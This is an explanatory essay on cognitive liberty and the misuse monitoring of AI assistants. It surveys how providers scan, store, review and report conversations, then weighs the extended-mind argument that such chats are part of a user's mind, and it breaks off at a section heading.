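# Cognitive liberty and the monitoring of AI assistants for misuse

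## What cognitive liberty means and how AI assistants are monitored

Cognitive liberty is the claimed right of each person to control their own thinking. It covers freedom from interference with the mind and freedom to use tools that change how one thinks. The idea grew out of arguments about drugs and brain science around 2000, and is now also applied to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to reason, plan and confide. The companies that run these assistants (the providers) scan conversations for signs of misuse, store them, refuse some requests and occasionally report a user to the police. Some philosophers and human-rights scholars hold that such conversations are part of the user's thinking and deserve the protection that human-rights law gives to thought. Others answer that this view misdescribes the mind, or that it would leave people unprotected from users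 who might hurt them.

For example, a man might keep a diary by typing to an assistant most nights. One evening, after his manager has humiliated him in front of colleagues, he writes that he would like to see the manager bleed, and describes for a page how it would happen. He has no plan to do it. He wants to work out why he is so angry, and by midnight he has a fairly sensible idea of what to say at work the next day. A page in a paper notebook would have gone into a drawer, but this one goes to a provider's servers, where one program writes the replies, another may score the text for danger, and an employee may read it.

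He may well not know this. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the policies and interfaces of five consumer assistants and finds a wide gap between the intimacy the products encourage and the ways providers reserve the right to use people's conversations. It cites an experiment by Julia Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots.

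### Where the term comes from

Wrye Sententia, a neuroethicist, and Richard Glen Boire, a lawyer, brought the term "cognitive liberty" into use through their small Californian organisation, the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics. They focused first on drugs, asking whether a state may forbid adults to alter their own consciousness and whether it may medicate people who refuse. The Center took the second question to the US Supreme Court as an outside party in *Sell v. United States* (2003), in which the government wanted to medicate a defendant against his will so that he could stand trial.

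Sententia (2004), in *Neuroethical Considerations*, defined cognitive liberty as everyone's basic right to think for themselves, to use "the full spectrum of his or her mind", and to decide what happens to their own brain chemistry. Later writers usually start from this definition. She was writing about the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, and she considered technologies that monitor cognition as well as ones that affect it.

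The definition combines two freedoms, and a person can accept one and reject the other. Freedom from interference protects people against others who would drug, coerce or manipulate them. Freedom to use mind-changing tools lets them take a drug, wear a device or run software if they choose. Someone who opposes forced medication may still think the state is right to ban cocaine. With AI assistants, a user who complains that an employee read the diary is appealing to the first freedom, and one who complains that the assistant would not discuss the fantasy is appealing to the second. The second complaint needs further argument, because Sententia and Boire were arguing against state prohibition, and a right to use a tool without punishment does not obviously oblige a company to supply it.

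Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, broadened the idea and brought it to a wider audience. Farahany (2023), in *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI*, describes it as "a right to self-determination over our brains and mental experiences". She keeps the freedom to use technologies that change the brain, and adds mental privacy and freedom of thought to the other half of the idea. The phrase "mental experiences" also covers more than brain chemistry, since a persuasive text can change what a person believes without any drug. The list of possible intruders has grown as well. *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), an article on her argument in the Duke journal Judicature, begins with employers who track their workers' attention and moods. In Shah's interview *Nita Farahany*, she calls for cognitive liberty to become a new international human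 right.

Her 2023 essay is directly about AI. She tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on scientific summaries and philosophical puzzles, and worried about made-up facts, amplified biases and the influence of fluent answers on her own thinking. These are concerns about how the assistant affects the user, and she does not discuss what the provider learns from the user. Anyone who invokes cognitive liberty against misuse monitoring is therefore extending her argument. The extension may be natural, since she includes mental privacy in cognitive liberty, but it needs its own defence.

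Cognitive liberty is still mostly a proposal. *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, observes that scholars of American constitutional law have concentrated on the case for protecting it, including how to define the right, where to ground it in history, and what it would imply. These scholars are asking courts to adopt a new doctrine.

### Mental privacy, mental integrity and freedom of thought

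Writers often run cognitive liberty together with three narrower ideas, and the diarist's page helps to pull them apart.

Mental privacy is control over who can learn the contents of one's mind. If a reviewer at the provider reads the page and does nothing else, mental privacy is the only one of the three that is even arguably at stake. Some defenders of the extended mind thesis, who hold that a tool outside the body can be a literal part of a person's mind, would say the page is part of the contents of the man's mind. But it may only be evidence of what he was thinking, like a letter.

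Mental integrity is protection against others altering or damaging one's mind without consent. Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers both mental and bodily integrity. Suppose the assistant had agreed with the man all evening until he believed that his manager deserved to die. That would injure his mental integrity even if nobody else had read the conversation.

Freedom of thought is the established human right among these. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects it in Article 18, and so does the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in its own Article 18. Lawyers generally read the right as allowing no limits on thought itself. A state that punished the man merely for having the fantasy would violate it. It is harder to say whether a fantasy typed into a company's product still counts as thought.

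Cognitive liberty overlaps with all three. What it adds is the freedom to use tools, which none of the others plainly contains.

### What happens to a message

Published policies give a fairly detailed picture of how OpenAI (which runs ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) handle a message. They show what providers permit themselves to do, which may differ from what they do in practice. Christakis is careful about this distinction and does not claim to audit anyone's internal systems.

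**Refusal by the model.** The assistant is the first filter. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It tries to let the model answer factual, historical and preventive questions about violence without giving operational detail. It also trains the model to notice warning signs that build up over one long conversation or several, when no single message looks alarming. The diarist has asked for nothing, so the model has little to refuse. If he had asked how to get into his manager's house unseen, it would probably have refused.

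On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced tighter limits on ChatGPT, to begin rolling out within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if other websites have the information. If a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when information could be misused. OpenAI is working to apply those stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, whether or not they show signs of violent intent. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on violence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A page of revenge fantasy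 could plausibly lead ChatGPT to end a chat, whatever the writer meant by it.

Separate programs automatically scan the conversation. OpenAI lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat"), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. These tools examine users' behaviour as well as their words. Anthropic gives the job to its Safeguards Team, and the policy tracker ConductAtlas reproduces the team's "detection and monitoring" clause. Florida investigators wrote in an arrest report that Anthropic's system monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. That is a police officer's summary, and the real classifiers may be subtler than a list of phrases.

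An assistant has to store a conversation at least long enough to answer the next message. How much longer the provider keeps it depends on the user's settings and on whether a person or program has flagged it. Anthropic lists its retention periods for consumer accounts in *How long do you store my data?*, and Google lists its own in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. OpenAI promises to delete cleared chats within 30 days, with exceptions that include chats from which it has already removed identifying details.

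| Provider | Kind of conversation | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deleted by the user | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | Deleted by the user | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | User allows training | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| Anthropic | Flagged as breaking the rules | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Google | Ordinary chat, default setting | 18 months (user may choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit) |
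| Google | Temporary chat | 72 hours |
| Google | Read by a human reviewer | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes it |

The flag matters more for the diarist than anything he does himself, because Anthropic reserves the right in all cases to keep chats as necessary to combat violations of its rules, even if he deletes the page in the morning. It is also odd that the scores are kept longer than the chats. A score that marks his page as threatening could be kept for five years after the page is gone, when nobody could check the score against it.

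OpenAI offers certain business customers a service with no data retention. Even under this service, it keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

**Human review.** All five providers that Christakis examined (the other two run Grok and DeepSeek) reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini's interface included a warning about this when he collected his material in February 2026.

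People read chats for two purposes. One is to rate answers so that the provider can improve its models. Google uses its own trained reviewers and outside contractors, and disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them. According to *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic limits access for training to a small number of staff and removes the link to the user's identity first. Users can opt out of this kind of reading.

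Users cannot opt out of having their conversations read for misuse. Google states that even with activity-saving switched off, or in a temporary chat, it still uses conversations to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". Anthropic may use flagged conversations to enforce its policies and improve its safety models, whatever the user has chosen about training. At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged conversation by looking at the surrounding exchange and at patterns in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI gives the reasonable explanation that software can pick up a signal but miss the intent behind it. Someone who uses an assistant as a diary has the best chance of being recognised as merely venting if a person reads the entry, but that is also the intrusion they would most resent. Reading more of the context makes the judgement fairer but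 also makes the review more intrusive.

**Warning or ban.** OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a case, send it for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules. Under the company's *Usage policies*, in force since 20 November 2026, people who break or circumvent its rules may lose access or face other penalties. If an offence merits a ban, OpenAI may disable the account, close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

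Anthropic reports that it received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, roughly 3%. This could mean that nearly all the original bans were sound, or that appeals rarely get a careful review.

**Referral to the police.** A referral is a report that the provider makes on its own initiative. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Al-Sibai reported in the magazine Futurism. By April 2026, OpenAI said that it tells the police about conversations that point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Adding "credible" narrows the test a little, but the new wording also drops "may", "serious" and "physical". OpenAI calls its criteria flexible because a user can pose a risk without spelling out the target, means and timing of an attack.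 Before any referral, OpenAI investigates a smaller set of cases in more depth, using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

OpenAI handles threats of self-harm differently. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reported that in 2025 the company did not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy, and directed them to crisis lines. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, but the parents cannot read the conversations.

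OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for this figure. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI refers cases sparingly or too readily without knowing how many conversations its software flagged or how many people its staff investigated. Regular reports should begin in early 2027. After the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, OpenAI also promised Canada's government direct points of contact with Canadian police to speed up referrals there.

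Anthropic's stated ground for sharing data with law enforcement is looser. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026, which says the company may share data where it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The quoted passage includes harm to property and does not require the harm to be imminent.

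The case Constantin reported is uncomfortably close to the diarist's. On 26 September a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, the messages went to human reviewers because of their severity, and the reviewers reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and court records list a felony charge under a Florida statute on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The sheriff said she later described using AI like a "diary". Unlike the imagined page, her messages named a target, stated an intention and mentioned a weapon, which would matter to a reviewer, but she and the diarist could give the same explanation of what they were doing.

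Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, discusses this alongside an earlier referral. In August a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. He wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Brinsa, a consultant, does not think that Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case, but he objects that its policies leave out who decides, how quickly, against what threshold, and what happens to conversations that fall below it. The objection is fair on the wording quoted above, which allows Anthropic to report on a good-faith belief about serious harm but does not let users work out what would meet that threshold.

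US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to the national clearing house for these reports.

Police, prosecutors and parties to lawsuits can also seek users' conversations from the provider. Google lists legal process and enforceable government requests among its grounds for processing Gemini chats. A 2025 version of Anthropic's policy on government requests generally rules out disclosure but makes an exception for emergencies that may involve imminent physical harm or death. This is stricter than the company's privacy policy, so Anthropic seems to have more room to volunteer a conversation than to provide one when an officer asks.

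A court can also override a deletion promise. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI fought the demand and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the preserved data.

### Monitoring, logging and refusal

Efforts to control misuse of AI assistants include at least three practices, which critics and defenders often argue about as if they were one. Monitoring means examining conversations, by software or by people, to find misuse. Logging means keeping conversations. Refusal means the assistant declines to help. Providers make referrals and impose most bans based on the results of monitoring.

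Each of these can exist without the others. A model running on a laptop with no internet connection can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent without anyone reading or storing the conversation. A provider can score a message with a classifier and then discard both the message and the score. Providers also have many reasons to keep conversations besides preventing harm. Christakis found that all five train on consumer chats by default, and that the advertisements OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026 can draw on past chats. If all providers stopped looking for misuse, they would still hold large stores of conversations, which a court could order them to produce.

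Different objections therefore apply to different practices. If the objection is that a stranger reads the diarist's page, the value at stake is mental privacy, which a refusal from the software does not violate. Someone who thinks adults should be free to explore any idea with any tool has reason to oppose refusals and bans, but not, by itself, an 18-month storage period. Someone who mainly fears that a prosecutor will read the page out in court should care most about logging, and prompt deletion would largely address that fear even if a classifier had scanned every line.

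The practices overlap in places. OpenAI's October measures make the assistant's answers depend on what its systems have detected in recent chats, so a refusal can result from monitoring. Suppose the diarist, a week after his bad evening, asks which kitchen knife stays sharp longest and gets a guarded reply. His earlier entry has changed what the assistant will tell him, even though nobody has read his diary or reported him.

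## The argument that conversations with an AI assistant are part of the user's mind

A man who learns that a stranger has read his diary will usually say that the stranger invaded his privacy. Some philosophers would support a stronger complaint, that the stranger has read part of his mind. Applied to AI assistants, their reasoning goes like this:

1. A tool outside the body is literally part of a person's mind if it plays the right role in that person's thinking.
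2. An AI assistant can play that role, and for some users it already does.
3. The records of those users' conversations are therefore contents of their minds.
4. The contents of a mind deserve the same protection wherever they are, so these records deserve the protection that people give to the brain.

If this argument is right, a provider that scans the diarist's page for threats does something closer to scanning his brain than to opening his mail. The first premise is the extended mind thesis, which philosophers have argued about since 1998. The last premise is ethical parity, the principle that interfering with an external part of the mind is as serious as interfering with the brain, other things being equal. The step from the second premise to the third may be the weakest point, although it looks like a formality.

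### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, start from the computer game Tetris, in which players have to decide whether a falling shape will fit a gap. A player can rotate the shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about three tenths of a second. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who worked out these times, found that players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, and not only to put it in place. If a chip in the player's brain rotated the shape, most people would call that thinking. The button does the same job outside the skull, and Clark and Chalmers point out that nobody can appeal to the skull to settle whether using the button is also thinking, because the skull's importance is what is in dispute.

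Their better-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. They add a twin of Otto with an identical brain, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there instead. They argue that because the two men have different beliefs despite their identical brains, the belief cannot be wholly in the head.

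Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto's notebook is part of his memory, as a patch of brain tissue is part of Inga's. This is a stronger claim than the uncontroversial one that notebooks help people remember.

Clark and Chalmers pick out four features that make the case convincing. Otto uses the notebook constantly and rarely acts without it when it would be relevant. He can get at the information easily. He automatically believes what he reads in it. And he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there. They treat the first three features as crucial but are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs subliminally. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would probably not qualify. They thought the internet "likely to fail on multiple counts" unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting.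 Few people fit that description in 1998, but it may now fit a fair number of those who talk to an assistant every day.

"The Extended Mind" says very little about ethics. Its last page suggests that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes "have the same moral significance as interfering with their person", and that some social activity might turn out to be less like communication and more like thought. Both remarks fit the diarist's case well, but the paper gives no argument for either.

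### Mental data, assault and cognitive invasion

In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), Spyridon Orestis Palermos, a philosopher at the University of Ioannina in Greece, narrows the thesis that tools can be part of a person's mind. He argues that a tool is part of the mind if and only if the person and the tool keep acting on each other while the person carries out a mental task. He uses this criterion to answer the objection that if a notebook can be part of a mind, so can the desk under it and the lamp above it. The lamp is excluded because it shines in the same way whatever its owner is thinking.

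The test comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. Carter and Palermos explain it in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016). If a person's thinking changes in response to a tool but the tool does not change in response to the person, the tool supplies an input and the two remain separate systems. If each keeps changing in response to the other, the pair has properties that neither has alone, and nobody can neatly divide what happens into the outputs of one and the inputs of the other. Carter and Palermos conclude that the two then form a single system. Long multiplication on paper passes the test because each digit a person writes affects their next thought, which affects the next digit. A shopping list fails, and so do friends' phone numbers on a SIM card, because the owner only reads them.

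Palermos uses the term "mental data" for information held in a device that passes the test. *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* (Capriati, 2026) takes the full definition from Palermos's 2025 book, which describes "dynamic and informationally integrated data" in the applications of such a device. New Books Network's *S. Orestis Palermos, "Cyborg Rights"* gives an example of such integration, a phone that shows its owner photographs of last year's holiday on the anniversary.

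Until recently, biology kept other people from reading the detailed contents of a mind, so the law had little need to forbid it. Palermos thinks that anyone who values this privacy should want mental data protected by technology as well as by law. Companies would use encryption and similar methods to build products in which nobody but the user could get at the data, even if a law demanded it. He concedes that this could do harm, for instance if access would help prevent a terrorist attack. Whether the protection has to be absolute is a separate dispute. His proposal is harder to carry out for an assistant than for a phone. A phone can keep its contents locked while its owner sleeps, but a provider's servers ordinarily have to process the diarist's words to answer them.

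Carter and Palermos apply the same reasoning to damaged devices. A British court held in 1994 that bodily injury can include injury to the parts of a victim's body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". Carter and Palermos argue that if a device is partly responsible for someone's faculties, deliberately wrecking it is plausibly an assault on that person as well as damage to property. They imagine a hacker who uses the same malware to disable two laptops, one new and one whose owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings until he uses it fluently. On their view, only the second owner is a victim of assault.

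An obvious objection is that people can restore a laptop from a backup. Carter and Palermos admit that this weakens the case for today's hardware, but they say it moves the problem to online accounts and cloud copies, and that companies such as Google and Apple might owe users much more than anyone has assumed. They conclude only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

The argument's most persuasive example is Neil Harbisson, an artist born without colour vision, who has a device in his skull that turns colours into sounds. Police at a demonstration tried to pull it off his head in 2012. If they had broken it, a charge of property damage would have seemed badly inadequate. But Harbisson has worn the device since 2004 and perceives the world through it, and the example may be persuasive largely because of these features, which a chat window lacks.

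In *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, the legal scholar Mala Chatterjee (2026) starts from a legal doctrine that treats certain objects as extensions of a person. She argues that it should cover objects that work as part of someone's mind in the way that clothes and glasses work with the body. Unlawful damage to these objects would resemble battery or false imprisonment. Unauthorised access to the information in them would be a "cognitive invasion", which she compares to coercion, compelled speech and self-incrimination. This describes the diarist's case better than assault does, because reading a conversation does not damage it. Whether it applies depends largely on what counts as unauthorised, since the diarist accepted terms of service that allow human review but very likely did not read them.

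According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Andy Clark has argued in his writing on generative AI that AI systems can in principle be part of a person's extended cognition. He recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that keep outside help from degrading the user's own thinking. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark says he expects people to get used to extended minds as they adopt "more personalized A.I." His hygiene advice, which calls for people to check what AI tells them, is in tension with the 1998 paper, in which Otto believes his notebook without checking it.

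In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected a GPT model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, so that it could retrieve passages before answering, and considered whether the model itself now had extended cognition. They concluded that it did not. This leaves open whether the user's mind extends to the model, so the paper does not add support for that claim.

### An assistant set against the conditions

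Whether an assistant could be part of someone's mind depends heavily on how they use it. The diarist might have typed to his assistant most nights for a year, with its long-term memory switched on so that it carries details from one conversation to the next. A tourist might use the same assistant once, to ask when the museum opens.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | The diarist's assistant | The tourist's question |
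|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | Yes, in one part of his life | No |
| Easy access | Yes | Usually, given a connection and an account | Yes, for a minute |
| Automatic belief | Yes | For reminders, perhaps; for new claims, it would be unwise | Perhaps, but unwise |
| Accepted in the past | Yes | Some of his own words, few of the assistant's | No |
| Continuous two-way interaction | Doubtful | Yes, during a conversation | Barely |

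The tourist fails the constancy condition, as the one-off guidebook did. The diarist passes, even though he would book a dentist's appointment without consulting anyone, because Clark and Chalmers allow for reliance limited to particular areas of life.

Clark and Chalmers excuse occasional interruptions in access, because Inga cannot use her memory while she sleeps. Losing access to an assistant can be more serious. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend themselves into online services become vulnerable if those services go down, and a provider can also ban a user permanently. Defenders can answer that Inga's memories are hers even though a surgeon could remove them.

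The requirement of automatic belief is the biggest problem for this argument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically accept what a language model tells them, and that doing so is the main way human-AI teams go wrong. A model that someone uses well is therefore "consulted, not extended". Oddly, users who believe whatever the assistant tells them would then have the clearest claim to privacy protection, and careful users would lose it.

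One way out is to distinguish what the user told the assistant from what the assistant adds. If it reminds the diarist that he quarrelled with the same manager in March, he may accept the reminder much as Otto accepts an address. If it tells him about employment law, he ought to check. Another way out is to drop the condition altogether, since people doubt their own memories fairly often without concluding that the memories belong to somebody else. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of extended-mind theorists who hold that a tool can count as part of the mind because it complements the brain, even if it works nothing like the brain. That view suits assistants better, since much of what they do is unlike anything Inga's memory does.

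The diarist wrote the page about the manager as a fantasy, so it does not record anything he believed or meant to do. Because the 1998 conditions include past acceptance, the page is one of the entries least likely to count as a belief of his, even though it is the most likely to set off a provider's classifier. It could still have been part of his thinking that evening, but deciding that requires a different test.

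Palermos's test nearly reverses the ranking of Otto's notebook and conversations with an assistant. A conversation passes easily, because each message shapes the reply and each reply shapes the next message. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, add that personalised systems develop a representation of the user's preferences and reasoning that changes along with the user. Otto's notebook does worse, because the address in it looks like the shopping list that Carter and Palermos exclude. Capriati reports Palermos's answer that Otto's whole process of storing and retrieving information extends beyond his head, even if the individual notes are not beliefs.

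The second premise holds for nearly anyone who thinks by typing under Palermos's test, which suits live exchange. It holds for fewer people under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, which suit stored notes that the user trusts, and then mainly for facts that they have given the assistant to remember.

Two scholars who examined intelligent personal assistants before ChatGPT's release, however, found that these did not fully meet the criteria for extended cognition, because they had capabilities that set them apart from ordinary tools. The scholars still recommended absolute legal protection for mental integrity, a strong conclusion that did not depend on the assistant being part of the mind.

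*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) proposes a looser category. A cognitive extender is something outside the person that improves their thinking while they are coupled to it, and whose benefit disappears when it is taken away. In the paper's example, someone who gives a whole novel to a translation program has outsourced the job, while someone who works through the text with the program, leaving it the easy passages and correcting its mistakes, is using an extender. Hernández-Orallo and Vold regard the tool's lack of autonomy as crucial, because an autonomous system would be a collaborator. The diarist's nightly conversations fit the description of an extender fairly well. An assistant that works alone for hours and returns a finished report does not, and people increasingly use assistants that way.

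Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of extenders is useful to designers, but it is too broad to support the fourth premise. It includes the sun, which helps people find their way, and nobody thinks that a builder who blocks the sun interferes with the minds of passing walkers. They also don't treat extenders as off limits to observers, since their recommendations cover how to monitor them "in a non-intrusive way".

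### Objections to the extended mind thesis

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to a mind is different from being part of one. A pianist depends on the piano throughout a performance, and the piano responds to every touch, but it does not become part of the pianist's hands. They also propose that thinking differs from everything else because thoughts have meaning in themselves, whereas ink on a page means something only because people have agreed to read it that way.

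Clark has replied that some of what goes on in the head also depends on convention. A student who pictures two overlapping circles to work out a problem about sets is surely thinking, even though the overlap means what it does because a teacher explained the convention. He adds that a single neuron does not think either, so the fact that a notebook would not think by itself is no objection. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, another defence of the thesis, presents Otto and Inga as having the same belief in different vehicles, one paper and one biological. These replies weaken the proposed mark, but they do less to defend Palermos's test, which relies on coupling more heavily than the 1998 conditions do. A composer working at the piano would seem to pass that test, and whether this result is welcome depends on one's prior view of the thesis.

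Robert Rupert accepts that people depend deeply on their tools but denies that the tools become part of them. In his view, which philosophers call embedded cognition, the mind stays inside the body. He points out that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack. For example, people find it harder to learn a new set of word pairs after learning a conflicting set. Clark replies that a Martian's memory could consist of different material and still be a memory.

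The scaffolding view, which is close to Rupert's, holds that tools support and shape thinking without being part of the mind. Kim Sterelny, who defends it, stresses that outside resources are often in shared spaces where other people can tamper with them, so users have reason to be wary. Commercial AI assistants fit this description fairly well.

Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, describe the disagreement as being about whether tools cause thinking or partly constitute it. Both sides agree that Otto needs his notebook to find the museum. The dispute is an odd foundation for a legal right, because if a stranger harms a diarist by reading his diary, the harm is the same under either view. Someone who thinks tools only support thinking can still argue for strong protection, on the grounds that people need to be able to think with their tools in private. Medical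 records get special protection without anyone having to show that they are part of the patient's body.

Critics also worry that minds would spread everywhere, a problem they call cognitive bloat. *Extended Implicit Bias* mentions libraries as one place minds might reach. The 1998 conditions exclude most libraries, and Palermos's test excludes the desk and the lamp. But Clark and Chalmers also accept that some other people could be part of a person's mind. They suggest that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about the meals he likes, and that a secretary or an accountant might do something similar.

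Combined with the fourth premise, this means that a detective who asks the waiter what the customer usually orders is intruding on the customer's mind, which hardly anyone would accept. Either the waiter is not part of the customer's mind, or some parts of a mind deserve much less protection than the brain. Either conclusion weakens the argument about assistants, because an assistant that listens, remembers and replies has a lot in common with the waiter.

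### Where an assistant differs from a notebook

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes assistants as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies the thing a user talks to as a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory. Unlike a notebook, an assistant with even rough equivalents of beliefs and desires seems more like a partner in conversation than a component of the user. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites research in which users of the companion chatbot Replika disagreed about this. Some called it artificial, and others saw it as "part of themselves or as a mirror".

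Chalmers's account does help with another objection, which is that one model may serve millions of people, and it would be strange if all their minds overlapped in it. Clowes and colleagues discuss a similar case, DBpedia, a public, machine-readable version of Wikipedia that could in principle form part of many minds. Giving each person exclusive access would be pointless, since everyone can already read the database, and harmful, since public scrutiny keeps it accurate. But if the relevant entity is the thread rather than the model behind it, a defender can say that the diarist's mind extends only to his own conversations and saved memories.

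The provider can also change an assistant whenever it likes. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* considers what it means for someone with a phone contract to pay monthly rent for part of their mind and find adverts in it. An assistant's provider can go further by replacing the model or making the replies colder, and the user may not be told. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone had slipped into his notebook. If the fourth premise is literally true, a routine software update is an intervention in a very large number of minds. Some defenders may welcome this conclusion and say providers should ask permission first. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* explores what the thesis would mean for protection against unwanted changes to the mind. Others may take the conclusion as a sign that ethical parity claims too much.

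Finally, Otto wrote every entry in his notebook himself, while an assistant writes much of each conversation. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the word "midtended" for thinking in which a generative system takes part in forming the user's intentions, which a notebook cannot do. If the diarist types half a sentence about his manager and the assistant finishes it with something more violent than he had in mind, it is hard to say whose thought the sentence expresses.

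Whether an assistant is part of the user's mind matters for blame as well as privacy. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system so completely that it counts as part of her mind. The system discriminates against some candidates. Much of the blame seems to fall on the developer if the system is only a tool, but the prejudiced decisions seem to be Janet's own if it is part of her mind. Similarly, a user who claims an assistant's words as his own thoughts to keep reviewers from reading them would have trouble disowning those words if they contained a plan to hurt someone.

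### Whether a stored conversation is a content of the mind

Even if the defenders are right and the diarist's mind extends to the assistant while he types, it does not follow that the provider's records are contents of his mind. Gertler separates two claims in the 1998 paper: that processing outside the brain can be part of someone's mind, and that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Gertler calls the second more contentious. Two-way interaction, the easiest test for an assistant to pass, supports only the first. A student's scrap paper may be part of her thinking while she multiplies, but it is strange to say that a cleaner who takes it out of the bin the next morning is holding the contents of the student's mind.

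Misuse monitoring can happen while the diarist is thinking, such as when a classifier scores a message as he sends it. It can also happen long afterwards, because Anthropic may keep a flagged copy for up to two years. If he has deleted the chat, he can no longer consult it, so the flagged copy plays no role in his thinking and fails every condition in the table. It is at most a record of his mind. Even brain recordings are hard to classify. *Is Your Neural Data Part of Your Mind?* (2022) examines a proposal that the law should treat neural data as a bodily organ, and finds its conceptual and legal basis unclear.

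Capriati also disputes this step, by questioning Palermos's comparison between access to a phone and mind-reading by brain scanner. In 2023 researchers used brain scans and AI to interpret people's thoughts, but they could not decode them word by word, and the lengthy procedure required the subject's consent. Palermos argues that phones should alarm people more, since they can give an intruder complete access to someone's memories. Capriati replies that most people still find mind-reading much worse, because thoughts resist exact translation into language, whereas text and photographs can move between devices because somebody has already translated them. Capriati ends the review by insisting that "we are not what we write, paint, or play".

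This is a good reason to deny that the diarist's page is a thought, but a weaker reason to give the page less protection. A reader can learn more from a page in plain English than from today's brain scans, so anyone who worries about exposure should find the translation alarming. The diarist also found out what he thought by typing, rather than typing up a finished thought. Clark and Chalmers describe a philosopher who develops her ideas as she writes, and Capriati's distinction between thoughts and their written versions is hardest to draw for people like her.

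Even a provider that accepted the whole argument would struggle to act on it. Clowes and colleagues imagine that Otto has moved his notes to an online store, where companies, hackers and governments could read them without being near him. Whether the notes are part of his mind depends on how often he uses them and how far he trusts them, so a company that wanted to look only at data outside anyone's mind would have to watch him closely to find out. It could avoid this by treating every conversation as part of somebody's mind, but then a tourist's question about opening hours would get the same protection as a diary.

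### Putting a disputed concept into law

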